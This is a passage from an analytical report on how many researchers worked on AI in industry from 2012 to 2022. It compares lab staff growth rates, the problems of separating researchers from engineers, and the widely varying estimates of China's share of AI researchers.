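Growth rates also depend on the source. In vendors' figures, OpenAI's staff doubles each year and Anthropic's grows 2.4-fold. The gap is much wider in press reports, which show annual growth of 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. Anthropic's growth is faster in the press figures because they started below the vendors' and have been catching up. When a source gives only a year, assigning the estimate to a different month can change the annual multiple by as much as 0.4.

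The disagreement over OpenAI's headcount begins a year after the period ends, so it does not directly affect the figures for 2012 to 2022. The earlier agreement between PitchBook and press reports is some reassurance about PitchBook's figures, although the two would also agree if PitchBook took its figures from the press. A series that used press reports up to 2023 and vendors' estimates afterwards would show OpenAI's staff doubling only because the source had changed.

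The gap probably had little effect on Whitfill and Wu's results either. In one test they dropped 2024 because AI systems might already have been helping with research that year. Dropping it also removed the observations most exposed to the gap, and the estimates barely changed, from 2.58 to 2.64 in one model and from −0.10 to −0.13 in the other.

### Why recent growth rates don't apply to the earlier decade

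Many published growth rates for AI labs cover the period since ChatGPT's release. Tadepalli cites estimates that staff grew about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and about 2.4-fold across AI labs as a group. He allows for a range from about 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold.

These rates do not hold for earlier years. If OpenAI had always grown 2.3-fold a year, its 770 staff in November 2023 would imply fewer than three people at the end of 2016, but its tax return listed 52. Growth from 52 to 770 is about 48% a year, and much of it seems to have come near the end of that period. If OpenAI had 220 to 450 people in 2022, its staff had grown by only 27% to 43% a year since 2016.

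DeepMind's growth was uneven even before ChatGPT. Its staff grew by about 54% a year from the acquisition to the end of 2016, doubled in 2017, and then grew by about 13% a year until the end of 2020. Growth averaged about 40% a year over the whole period, but an estimate based only on 2017 would have been 100%.

Staff figures from both labs also overstate how fast the industry grew. Both labs started small and became famous, and a lab with a few dozen people can double its staff more easily than a company that already has a thousand researchers. Google, Microsoft and IBM had large research groups early in the decade. In Element AI's conference data, which include universities, the number of authors grew by only about 11% a year from 2015 to 2018.

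The wrong growth rate would also distort estimates of the total amount of research done. In the earlier example, the number of industry researchers rises from 1,000 in 2012 to 10,000 in 2022, which gives about 39,000 researcher-years. If an analyst kept the 2022 figure but assumed 2.3-fold growth a year, the estimate for 2012 would be two or three industry researchers worldwide, and the total for the decade would fall to about 12,000 researcher-years.

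## Whether the counts separate researchers from engineers

When the computer scientist Andrew Ng left the Chinese search company Baidu in 2017, he wrote that its AI group had grown to roughly 1,300 people, including 300 at Baidu Research (Quartz, *Baidu's artificial intelligence wizard Andrew Ng has resigned from the company*). MIT Technology Review, relaying a professor's comments on the departure, put the team at "over 1,300 researchers". That figure includes about 1,000 people outside the research lab, so it is more than four times the lab's headcount.

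Most counts rely on something easier to observe than research itself, such as a PhD, a job title, authorship of a paper or a named contribution to a major AI system. All four measures include some engineers and miss some researchers.

### PhDs

Element AI counted only people with PhDs in its 2018 LinkedIn search. This excludes most AI practitioners, because few AI jobs need a doctorate. *U.S. Demand for AI-Related Talent* (Toney and Flagg, 2020) found that only 6% of US adverts for core AI jobs in 2019 listed a PhD as the minimum, while 80% listed a bachelor's degree.

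Inside a technology company, a PhD is much less useful for telling researchers from engineers. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), whose author had worked at the company for more than ten years, reports that most of Google's PhD holders were software engineers, not research scientists. A PhD filter counts all of them as researchers, including those who only build products. MobileSyrup called everyone in Element AI's 2018 total a researcher, but also described them as capable of working in "AI research and applications", which covers both researchers and engineers.

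The filter also leaves out researchers without doctorates. Anthropic's *Join the team making AI safe*, a recruitment page, says about half of technical staff have "a PhD of some sort" and mentions several colleagues who never went to college.

Suppose a lab has 40 researchers, 30 of them with PhDs, and 60 engineers, 20 of them with PhDs. A search for PhDs finds 50 people, only 25% more than the true number of researchers. The total is this close because the search includes 20 engineers and misses 10 researchers, and these errors partly cancel.

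### Job titles

Job titles separate researchers from engineers well at some companies and badly at others. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) compared job adverts and staff accounts from six companies. At Microsoft, people in the research division have the title "Researcher", while similar specialists in product teams are usually "Applied Scientists". Anthropic gives research and engineering hires the same title, "Member of Technical Staff", so a search by title can't separate them.

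A search for research scientists at Meta can find people who mainly write software. Piskala quotes one new hire who had a standard software engineering interview and expected to work mostly on backend code and tools.

Counting only Google's research scientists would miss software engineers who do research. *Software Engineering at Google* describes the two working on the same teams, and people in either role could do original research and publish it. Google required research scientists to have an outstanding publication record and judged them on their research, but the paper describes little other difference between the jobs.

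Piskala's evidence comes mostly from after 2022, but Google already worked this way by 2012. In *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012) wrote that the company deliberately blurred the line between research and engineering. Most commonly, a product team produced new research while solving its own problems. MapReduce and BigTable, two systems for handling very large amounts of data, came about this way. Google's research group also ran some production services. A person's department was therefore no better than their title for telling whether they were a researcher or an engineer.

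Differences in how companies title the same work weaken any count based on job roles, including the 1% research share in Element AI's 2020 report. If two companies each have 100 people doing the same research, but the second calls 70 of them software engineers, a title search will find 100 researchers at the first and 30 at the second.

### Page and Heston's study of five companies

Page and Heston (2020), in *The U.S. AI Industry’s Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, came unusually close to counting industry researchers. They wrote the analysis for Foretell, a forecasting project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and covered Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. They used a different source for each of three measures:

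| Measure | Source | What they included | Result for the five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | LinkedIn | People who listed machine learning as a skill and whose job function LinkedIn classified as "Research" | Up 27% from June 2019 to June 2020 |
| Job adverts | Burning Glass, a database of online adverts | Research jobs that required machine learning | Up more than sevenfold from 2013 to 2019 |
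| AI papers | Dimensions, a database of publications | Papers that a classifier recognised as AI | Roughly flat from 2013 to 2019 |

Staff numbers rose at all five companies, disproportionately at Amazon. The 27% figure is a rare direct measure of growth in something like the number of industry AI researchers, but it covers only one year. Profile edits could have inflated it, as in other LinkedIn counts, and the count would probably miss a software engineer doing research at Google.

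Page and Heston had staff numbers for only two dates, so they used job adverts to follow research activity over a longer period. They justified this by comparing the 20 companies with the most adverts for machine-learning researchers. Those that advertised more also tended to employ more such researchers.

That comparison doesn't show that adverts track a company's headcount over time. Adverts reflect hiring rather than headcount, and only loosely. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that a company might make one hire from an advert, or ten, or none.

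Adverts can therefore rise sevenfold while staff numbers rise much less. Suppose that the five companies began 2013 with 1,000 researchers, hired 100 that year, and increased their hiring by the same percentage each year to reach 700 in 2019. If nobody left, the number of researchers would only have tripled, from 1,100 at the end of 2013 to about 3,300 at the end of 2019.

Even a tripling would be hard to reconcile with a flat number of papers if each researcher had kept publishing at the same rate. Page and Heston offered several explanations but said their analysis did not test them.

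Less of the companies' research may have been suitable for publication, so counts based on papers would miss a growing share of researchers. But some of these people may have moved into product work while keeping a research title, which would make the LinkedIn count too high. If both happened, the true number of researchers would be between the two counts.

Each paper may also have needed more work. If so, the number of papers would be a poor measure of growth, but a count of individual authors could still be reasonably accurate, because larger teams put more names on each paper. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) offers some support for this. It found that teams of co-authors grew between 1995 and 2020 at both universities and companies.

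Paper-based counts would be most misleading if companies chose to publish a smaller share of their research over time. If 60% of 1,000 researchers publish in one year and 20% of 3,000 publish six years later, both years have 600 authors, and an author count would show no growth. The undercount would also be largest in the later years, when most of the decade's research took place.

Foretell asked forecasters to predict the number of AI papers per research advert at the five companies in 2020. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the ratio of AI publications to machine learning research job* (2020) records the question and its outcome. The ratio fell from 0.78 in 2017 to 0.52 in 2018, then rose to 0.73 in 2019 and to between 0.9 and 1.2 in 2020.

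These numbers understate the increase in 2020, because publication databases add some papers late and the 2020 result used only the data available by 1 January 2021. On the same basis, the ratio for 2019 was 0.57, so it rose by at least 58% in a year.

If adverts rose sevenfold while papers stayed flat, the ratio of papers to adverts must have been about 5 in 2013, so nearly all of the fall had happened by 2017. After that, the ratio moved up and down, whereas Page and Heston had described a consistent fall.

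The 2020 rise in papers per advert may reflect less hiring rather than more openness. Element AI said in October 2020 that the pandemic had reduced demand for AI talent. If companies posted fewer adverts but kept their researchers, the ratio would have risen without any change in how much each researcher published.

### Authorship

Authorship is evidence that someone contributed to research, whatever their job title. Counting authors therefore includes the Google software engineers whom a title search misses, but it can't separate them from research scientists. Anthropic reports that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, so author order doesn't reliably distinguish the two groups either. *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline* is similarly ambiguous, calling the 675 authors in MacroPolo's NeurIPS sample both "practitioners" and "elite engineers".

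Counting authors misses researchers whose work stays inside the company, and gaps in publication databases make the undercount worse. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) counted authors at leading AI companies using OpenAlex, a database of academic work. OpenAlex had so little usable data on OpenAI that the team found and labeled 82 more publications by hand. Without them, the count would have made OpenAI look much smaller than it was.

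### Contributor lists for major AI systems

Papers on landmark systems show more directly who did frontier work. They also show how much larger the teams became:

| System | Year | What it did | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Recognised objects in photographs | 3 authors |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Played the board game Go | 20 authors |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Generated text | 31 authors |
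| Gopher | 2021 | Generated text | 82 contributors |

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The paper lists all three under the University of Toronto, so it adds nobody to a count of industry researchers for that year. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo.

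*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, shows how much engineering a large model had come to need. It lists what individual authors did. Six optimised OpenAI's computing clusters to run the largest models efficiently, and a seventh wrote fast code for the graphics chips used in training. At least 7 of the 31 authors (23%) therefore did substantial engineering work. Another six worked on subjects such as fairness, misuse and how people judged the model's writing.

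DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), lists its 82 contributors by task. Of these, 18 appear only under training infrastructure, the shared code library or the systems for running the finished model. Nine managed the project or its resources. Engineers made up a substantial part of both teams, and the larger team had more of them. But the papers divide the work differently, and many people did several kinds of work, so the lists can't show whether engineers' share of frontier teams rose between 2020 and 2021.

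The length of a contributor list also can't be used as a minimum for a lab's research staff, because some people on it aren't researchers or don't work for the lab. Besides the nine managers, the Gopher list includes three people who did their work at Google and one who contributed during an internship. Jared Kaplan, a GPT-3 author, was affiliated with both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI.

An author list also can't set a maximum for a lab's researcher headcount, because other researchers there are working on other projects. DeepMind had about 350 staff at the end of 2016, the year it published the AlphaGo paper with 20 authors. It had more than 1,000 in the autumn of 2021, so the Gopher author list is equivalent to about 8% of its workforce. Two of AlphaGo's authors, Dominik Grewe and Julian Schrittwieser, appear only in Gopher's acknowledgements, as do ten people whom the Gopher team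 thanked for keeping experiments running reliably.

The length of a list also depends on the rule for inclusion, which many labs don't state. Meta stated its rule for a later model, Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) lists people as "core contributors" if they worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project, and as "contributors" if they worked on it for at least one-fifth, so it omits anyone who worked on it for less time.

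A stated rule lets readers estimate how much work a list represents. If a one-year project had 100 people in each of Meta's categories, all working full-time while they were on it, they would have put in between 87 and 167 person-years. Without a rule, even this range can't be calculated. A more recent Google report, *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (Martín, Globerson and colleagues, 2025), gives only a general warning. It names the direct contributors to the report and describes the report as "only a small part of the wider effort".

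Adding up the author lists of papers on different systems doesn't give a headcount. Ilya Sutskever was an author of the AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3 papers, so he would be counted three times.

### Whether to count research engineers

The case for counting research engineers is that large experiments can't happen without them. OpenAI's job advert *Research Engineer* says the best deep learning results increasingly come from work at massive scale, which requires engineers comfortable with large distributed systems. DeepMind's adverts, as Piskala quotes them, give research engineers a leading part in "developing and scaling novel algorithmic methods". Anthropic says large models have "dissolved" the boundary between research and engineering.

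These are recruitment materials, and labs competing for engineers have a reason to promise them interesting research. Anthropic also says that its applicants' experience is "strongly bimodal", so most still come from either a research or an engineering background. But the GPT-3 and Gopher papers support the labs' main point, since engineers did essential work on both models.

It can also be hard to say which tasks are research. Piskala gives the example of speeding up training across many machines. An engineer could improve the software that synchronises the machines, or change the learning algorithm so that the machines need to synchronise less often. Changing the algorithm looks more like research, but the same person might try both in a week to solve the same problem.

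The case against including engineers is that the count would then take in many people who work on products. Amazon expects its applied scientists to bring their algorithms into production, and Spector and colleagues wrote that research at Google usually meant writing production code, or something close to it, from the first day. Few sources have a separate category for research engineers, so an analyst who wants to include them often has to include all engineers. In Element AI's 2020 figures, adding everyone in engineering to those in research would raise the total from 4,800 to about 187,000.

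This problem has probably grown at the leading labs since 2022. Denain and Hutcheson found that research accounted for only 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's in March 2026.

Whether to include research engineers should depend on the purpose of the count. A count of the labour that went into frontier AI should include the engineers who worked on it, because leaving them out would understate the effort. A count of the people looking for new methods should include engineers only if they mainly did that work. It is best to report researchers and engineers separately, so that readers can add the figures if they need to.

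Combining researchers and engineers can also distort estimates of growth. In the earlier example, the number of industry researchers rises from 1,000 in 2012 to 10,000 in 2022, or 26% a year. If there were one research engineer for every two researchers in 2012 and two engineers for every researcher in 2022, the combined group would grow from 1,500 to 30,000, or 35% a year.

### What each source separates

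Frontier work is even harder to isolate than research. A NeurIPS paper or a "Research" label on LinkedIn doesn't show whether someone was trying to advance the most capable systems. Staff totals for leading labs are a closer measure, but they include people on other projects and in support jobs.

In the table, "fully" means that a source puts the group in its own category, even if it misclassifies some people. "Partly" means that the source's method favours the group but still mixes it with others.

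| Source | Who it counts | Separates researchers from engineers? | Separates frontier from other research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 2017 | Members in technical AI roles | Not at all | Not at all |
| Tencent, 2017 | Company staff, academics and students | Not at all | Not at all |
| Diffbot, 2018 | People with machine-learning skills | Not at all | Not at all |
| Element AI, 2018 and 2019 | AI specialists with PhDs on LinkedIn | Partly | Not at all |
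| Element AI, 2020 | People in technical AI roles, divided by role | Fully | Not at all |
| Page and Heston, 2020 | People with machine-learning skills in research jobs at five companies | Fully | Not at all |
| MacroPolo, 2018 to 2022 | NeurIPS authors | Partly | Not at all |
| Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2021 | Authors with at least five years of publications | Partly | Not at all |
| Miserocchi and colleagues, 2026 | Conference authors matched to job histories | Partly | Not at all |
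| Interface, 2025 data | AI workers in three tiers, with researchers and engineers together in the top tier | Not at all | Not at all |
| DeepMind and OpenAI staff disclosures | All staff | Not at all | Partly |
| PitchBook, as used by Whitfill and Wu | All staff at four leading labs | Not at all | Partly |
| GPT-3 and Gopher contributor lists | People with a named part in one system | Partly | Fully, but only for that system |

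## China's share of AI researchers

For the years up to 2022, published estimates of China's share of the world's AI researchers range from under 3% to 28%, or up to 47% when everyone who studied in China is included. Much of the spread comes from conflating three groups that only partly overlap: researchers who trained in China, those who work there, and those who work for a Chinese company.

| Researcher | Trained in China | Works in China | Works for a Chinese company |
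|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University graduate at Google in California | Yes | No | No |
| Peking University graduate at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stanford graduate at Tencent's lab in Seattle | No | No | Yes |
| Peking University graduate who became a professor there | Yes | Yes | No |

Most studies treat the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as where they trained, which can give quite different results from using their birthplace. For its 2017 white paper, Tencent Research Institute profiled about 50 heads of AI teams at ten large technology companies and found that 32% were Chinese-born but only about 16% held a degree from a Chinese university.

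### Start-up staff and LinkedIn profiles in 2017

The most quoted early estimates of the number of AI researchers in China and the United States come from Tencent Research Institute, which counted 39,200 employees at 592 Chinese AI start-ups and 78,700 at 1,078 American ones. These totals include all employees, not only researchers, and leave out the AI teams of large companies such as Baidu and Google.

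The label changed as others repeated the numbers. The World Economic Forum's *China or America* calls the Chinese start-up employees "AI experts". *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 Future of Humanity Institute study by Jeffrey Ding, calls them "AI researchers", although a footnote explains that Tencent's method focused on employees at AI companies.

Ding also divided the two figures by Tencent's world total of 300,000 AI experts, which gave shares of 13.1% and 26.2%. That total includes 100,000 people at universities, as well as staff at large technology companies. The national figures include neither group. China's share of the earlier estimate of about 185,000 start-up employees worldwide was 21%.

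China's position also varied greatly with the kind of start-up. Tencent Research Institute divided the employees into three layers of the industry:

| Layer | China | United States | China's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and chips | 1,300 | 17,900 | 7% |
| Underlying AI technology | 12,000 | 29,400 | 29% |
| Applications | 24,300 | 31,400 | 44% |

If start-ups working on applications had fewer researchers per employee than other start-ups, China's share of start-up researchers was smaller than its share of start-up staff.

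The white paper's estimates for large companies are closer to a count of researchers. It estimated that Baidu and Tencent each had 500 to 1,000 people in AI research and development, and that six companies, including these two, had 5,000 to 8,500 in total. The two Chinese companies had 20% of the total at the low ends of the ranges and 24% at the high ends. Their share could be as low as 13% if they were at the low ends and the other four companies at the high ends, or as high as 33% in the opposite case. The share also depends on which companies are included, and the six exclude Alibaba, Amazon, Apple and Intel.

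This share counts researchers by employer rather than location, and some of Baidu's researchers worked in California. The white paper lists about 300 people at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab, more than twice as many as in the other Baidu Research teams whose sizes it gives. The 300 may be too high, because Andrew Ng gave the same number for all of Baidu Research.

LinkedIn's count from the same year gives China a much lower share. According to China Daily (2017), China ranked seventh in the world with just over 50,000 people, or 2.6% of LinkedIn's total. A few months later, Element AI's LinkedIn search for recent PhDs put China's share at 1.9%.

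Both LinkedIn shares are almost certainly too low because LinkedIn covers China poorly, as the AI Index warned. If, for example, 20% of AI staff in China and 80% of those elsewhere had a profile, the 50,000 people LinkedIn counted in China would represent 250,000, and China's share would be about 10%.

The gap was probably widest at Chinese companies. TechNode reports that, according to LinkedIn, half of the biggest AI employers in China were American firms. Employees of American firms have more reason to keep a profile on an American site, so LinkedIn's data may cover the staff of foreign companies in China better than Baidu's staff. LinkedIn also had a commercial interest in the subject because it was trying to keep a foothold in China, and TechNode thought the report was clearly aimed at that market.

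### Tsinghua University's count

Deng's *China's AI industry gets the most funding* (2018) reports a very different total, calculated by Tsinghua University. Tsinghua counted 18,232 people in China's AI talent pool at the end of 2017, or 8.9% of the world total, and put the US share at 13.9%. These percentages imply about 205,000 people worldwide and 28,500 in the United States. Synced's *New Report Says Chinese AI is Rich in Funding* (2018) gives the US share as 13.2%, but this is probably an error, because *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents*, from China's patent office (CNIPA), also gives 13.9%.

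Neither Deng nor Synced explains how Tsinghua found these people. Tsinghua ranked them by H-index, which requires a record of each person's publications and citations. Someone has an H-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. CNIPA also calls the people on the list "AI technology research talents". Tsinghua therefore probably built the list from papers, and perhaps patents as well, since it analysed both. Such a list would include university staff and miss company researchers who don't publish.

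Fewer than 1,000 AI researchers in China had a high H-index, about a fifth of the number in the United States. China had 64% as many researchers as the United States overall, so the gap was much wider among those with a high H-index. China's researchers had entered the field more recently, which may explain part of the gap, because an H-index can only rise over a career.

Tsinghua's 8.9% is also hard to reconcile with its own figure for China's share of the world's AI papers, which Synced reports as 27.68%, up from 4.26% in 1997. Together, the two shares would mean that researchers in China each wrote about three times as many papers as the world average.

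Other explanations are more likely. A paper with one author in China may count as a Chinese paper even if its other authors work abroad. A list of people compiled over many years would also give more weight to the period when China published little. And software that matches authors by name merges different people more often when many of them share a name, as happens with Chinese names in the Latin alphabet. The last two problems would make China's share of people too low, so 8.9% is more likely an underestimate than an overestimate.

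Tsinghua trains AI researchers, and a talent shortage is an argument for giving universities more money and student places. Its report criticized Chinese research as short of original results, but that criticism supports the same argument.

### MacroPolo's results for 2018 to 2022

MacroPolo's studies of NeurIPS authors separate training from work more clearly than any of these counts. The figures for training come from MacroPolo, and Sheehan and Zhuang give the shares for workplaces:

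| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in China | 29% | 47% |
| Worked at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| Worked at an American institution | 59% | 42% |

China trained 29% of NeurIPS authors in 2019, more than any other country. Of these authors, 56% worked at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. That 37% made up about 11% of all authors, roughly the same as the total share working at Chinese institutions, so nearly everyone at those institutions must have trained in China.

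MacroPolo didn't publish the equivalent percentages for 2022, but the table sets a limit on them. If everyone at a Chinese institution in 2022 had trained in China, 28 of every 47 Chinese-trained authors worked at one, or about 60%. China's workplace share therefore rose from 11% to 28% because the share of authors who had trained in China and the proportion of them who worked at Chinese institutions each grew about 1.6-fold.

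The number of researchers at American institutions can grow even as their share falls. If the number of NeurIPS authors grew as fast as the number of papers, it would have risen from about 5,000 in 2019 to about 9,350 in 2022. The number at American institutions would have risen by a third, from about 2,950 to 3,900, and the number at Chinese institutions would have risen almost fivefold, from about 550 to 2,600.

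Sampling error can't explain a change of 17 percentage points, even though the samples were small. Some of the change might have occurred because Chinese universities and companies encouraged more of their existing staff to publish at NeurIPS.

The 2018 results fit the same trend. MacroPolo estimated that about 25% of that year's authors were Chinese-born and that 33% of this group worked at Chinese institutions, which comes to about 8% of all authors. MacroPolo defined origin slightly differently, using the location of a person's high school when it could find it.

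MacroPolo drew lessons for American immigration policy from these figures. It used the 2019 data to calculate what would happen if the United States cancelled the visas and immigration status of every researcher from China and they all went home. The United States would lose 29% of its researchers and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds, leaving it with about 42% of the authors and China with about 28%. MacroPolo found those same shares in 2022, although no such expulsion had taken place.

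### Few researchers had moved back

Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up suggests that Chinese researchers did not leave America in large numbers, despite the change in shares. Of 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions in the 2019 sample, 87 were still at American institutions by 2025, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries. With a sample of 100, the true proportion still at American institutions could plausibly be between 80% and 94%.

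The ten who went to China equal about 1.5% of the 675 people in the original sample. Even if they had all left by 2022, their moves would explain only a small part of the 17-point increase in China's share. Most of the growth must have come from people who were not at American institutions in 2019, including younger researchers who had never left China.

Among those who returned, two founded start-ups, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A headcount gives influential researchers like him the same weight as any other author, so it is a poor measure of how much China gained from the people who returned.

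Evidence from inside China also suggests that home-trained researchers drove the growth. In BOSS Zhipin's data in the 2017 white paper, graduates of foreign universities made up about 8% of AI talent in China, up from 5.2% in 2015. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* examined more than 200 researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country for study or work. DeepSeek is only one company and was founded in 2023, after the period covered here, but its researchers' careers fit the pattern that the NeurIPS shares imply.

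Sheehan and Zhuang work for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and argue that the United States should do more to attract foreign researchers. Their main finding is reassuring for the United States, so it doesn't obviously help that argument. They worry more about people who now choose not to go to America at all, whom a study of researchers who were already there can't count.

### Which country a foreign-owned lab belongs to

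In its 2018 study, MacroPolo assigned researchers at multinational organisations to the country where the organisation was headquartered. It counted a researcher at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing as working for an American institution. By the same rule, a researcher at Baidu's lab in California would count as working for a Chinese one. MacroPolo also counted institutions headquartered in Hong Kong as Chinese.

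MacroPolo did not assign researchers to countries consistently in its 2019 data. It used an institution's headquarters to decide who worked at an American institution, but used researchers' physical location to chart where those trained in China had ended up. MacroPolo didn't state a rule in its summary of the 2022 results. It said it wanted the results to be comparable, so it probably used headquarters for workplaces again.

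Both versions exist for 2019, so the net effect can be estimated. MacroPolo found that 34% of Chinese-trained authors were physically in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang, using the same dataset, found that 37% were at Chinese institutions. About 196 people in the sample had trained in China, so the difference is about six people, or less than 1% of the whole sample.

It is odd that more people were at Chinese institutions than in China, because assigning Microsoft's Beijing staff to the United States should have the opposite effect. Staff at Chinese companies' labs abroad would raise the institutional count relative to the location count, as would researchers in Hong Kong if the location chart listed it separately. The net difference may therefore hide larger differences that nearly cancel. A difference of six people is also too small to rely on, since the published percentages imply that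 about 110 Chinese-trained authors worked at American institutions, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang counted exactly 100.

A rough calculation suggests that the rule matters much more for industry than for the field as a whole. If 2% of NeurIPS authors in 2019, or about 100 people, worked in China at foreign-owned labs, then using physical location instead would have raised MacroPolo's estimate of China's share of all authors from 11% to 13%, ignoring Chinese labs abroad.

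In Element AI's conference data, 23% of authors worked in industry. If the same was true of NeurIPS authors overall and of those at Chinese institutions, Chinese companies employed 11% of industry authors. Adding the 100 people at foreign-owned labs in China, who would all be company staff, would bring the share of industry authors working in China to about 20%. This assumes that those labs employed 2% of all NeurIPS authors. If they employed 1%, the share would be about 15%.

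Counting researchers by their employer's headquarters better shows which companies control the research, while counting them by where they work better describes a country's labour market. An estimate of China's share needs to state which method it uses.

### Other years and later databases

The published shares don't form a continuous series for the decade. For the early years, the best figures come from the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy counted the authors of its presentations by the location of their organisation, and the Future of Humanity Institute reproduces the results. The table joins them to MacroPolo's:

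| Year | Conference | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AAAI | 13.1% | 49.3% |
| 2013 | AAAI | 15.9% | 56.3% |
| 2014 | AAAI | 21.9% | 47.0% |
| 2015 | AAAI | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| 2019 | NeurIPS | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | 28% | 42% |

China's share in the table falls by almost half between 2015 and 2019, most likely because the data switch from AAAI to NeurIPS, where researchers in China were less well represented. At AAAI, China's count rose from 50 in 2012 to 138 in 2015, while the American count rose from 189 to 326, so growth was well under way before MacroPolo began its studies. China's share was also low, at 11%, in Element AI's data for 21 conferences in 2018, so NeurIPS was not unusual at that time.

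The choice of conference or database matters even more for the most senior researchers. Peng's *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* describes a 2025 study by the China office of the UN Industrial Development Organisation (UNIDO) and Dongbi Data, a technology firm in Shenzhen. The study covered nearly 200,000 researchers and more than 96,000 papers published between 2015 and 2024. Of the 100 people it ranked highest, 50 worked in China and 20 in the United States.

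Earlier lists of leading researchers gave almost the opposite result. Tencent Research Institute found that 63% of its 204 leading academics were in the United States. At NeurIPS 2018, 10 of the 113 authors with papers chosen for oral presentation were Chinese-born, and all 10 worked at American institutions or were about to join them. China's research improved greatly in the following years, but the ranking method also affects the result. UNIDO and Dongbi ranked people by their papers and citations over the whole decade, which favours those who publish a lot.

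The total of nearly 200,000 covers ten years of papers, so it isn't a headcount for any single date. UNIDO's office in China promotes investment and technology there, and Dongbi sells data services, so both had reason to welcome a ranking that showed China ahead.

Digital Science, which owns the publication database Dimensions, counted 30,000 active AI researchers in China, according to Research Information's *China outpacing rest of the world in AI research*. The underlying data run from 2000 to 2024, according to Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), and the count refers to the end of that period. It is unclear whether the count includes students, because Digital Science mentions "a massive student and postdoctoral population" alongside it.

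If this figure and Tsinghua's were comparable, China would have gone from 18,232 researchers in 2017 to 30,000 in 2024, growth of about 7% a year. That is inconsistent with the almost fivefold increase at NeurIPS in three years, unless most of the new NeurIPS authors had already been publishing elsewhere. The two counts almost certainly used different definitions of an AI researcher. Digital Science also has a commercial interest in the study, which advertises a database the company sells.

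The trend continued after 2022. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found that Chinese and American institutions accounted for much of the authorship. According to the headline of a Chinese news report on Ma and Yang's study of the same conference, nearly 60% of the researchers had first degrees from China and 41%, apparently of the whole group, worked there. Praas and colleagues also found that many leading authors held both university and company posts, which makes it harder to say which of them belong to industry.

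### China's share of industry researchers

None of these estimates measures the share of the world's industry researchers who work in China or for Chinese companies.

| Estimate | China's share | Main obstacle to using it for industry researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, 2017 | About 21% of start-up employees | Includes all staff and leaves out large companies |
| LinkedIn, March 2017 | 2.6% of technical AI staff | Includes engineers and misses most people in China |
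| Tsinghua, end of 2017 | 8.9% of AI talent | Probably mixes universities with companies |
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 11% of NeurIPS authors | Includes academics and students, and assigns foreign-owned labs to their home country |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | 28% of NeurIPS authors | Same as for 2019 |

MacroPolo's shares are the best starting point because they at least count people who do research. Converting them requires one more quantity:

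China's share of industry researchers = China's share of all researchers × (industry proportion in China ÷ industry proportion worldwide)

If researchers in China are as likely to work for companies as researchers elsewhere, the fraction equals 1 and China's share of industry researchers is the same as its share of all researchers in the field. If they are half as likely, China's share of industry researchers is half its share of the field.

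Some evidence suggests that the fraction was below 1 in the late 2010s. According to TechNode, LinkedIn reported in 2017 that many of China's AI specialists were in academia rather than industry. Tsinghua found that Chinese companies, unlike companies abroad, filed fewer AI patents than their country's universities and research institutes. It also found that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were far behind IBM, Microsoft, Samsung and Google in patents and papers. This may have changed by 2024. Digital Science reports that China was then ahead of the United States in patents and company-affiliated research, by a factor of ten on some measures.

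If the fraction is between a half and 1, Chinese companies employed about 5% to 11% of the world's industry researchers in 2019. Including foreign-owned labs in China could raise the upper figure to about 20%. Tencent's estimates for six large companies also gave the Chinese ones about a fifth of the R&D staff, so 20% is a reasonable upper limit with or without foreign-owned labs. For 2022, the same method gives Chinese companies 14% to 28%. If foreign-owned labs in China still employed 2% of all authors, the upper figure for people working in China would be about 37%.

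Defensible ranges for China's share are therefore about 5% to 20% for the late 2010s and 15% to 35% for 2022. These ranges are judgements, not statistical margins of error, and they assume that NeurIPS authors are spread between countries roughly as other researchers are. The AAAI figures show that this assumption could be wrong by a factor of two. Prospectuses from companies such as SenseTime can test the estimates for single firms, but they don't add up to a national total.

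The share of industry researchers who trained in China was probably higher than either range suggests, because American companies employed so many of them. Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 people still at American institutions. Nearly half of these worked for companies, mostly at seven large firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

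## How far the sources disagree, and what range they support

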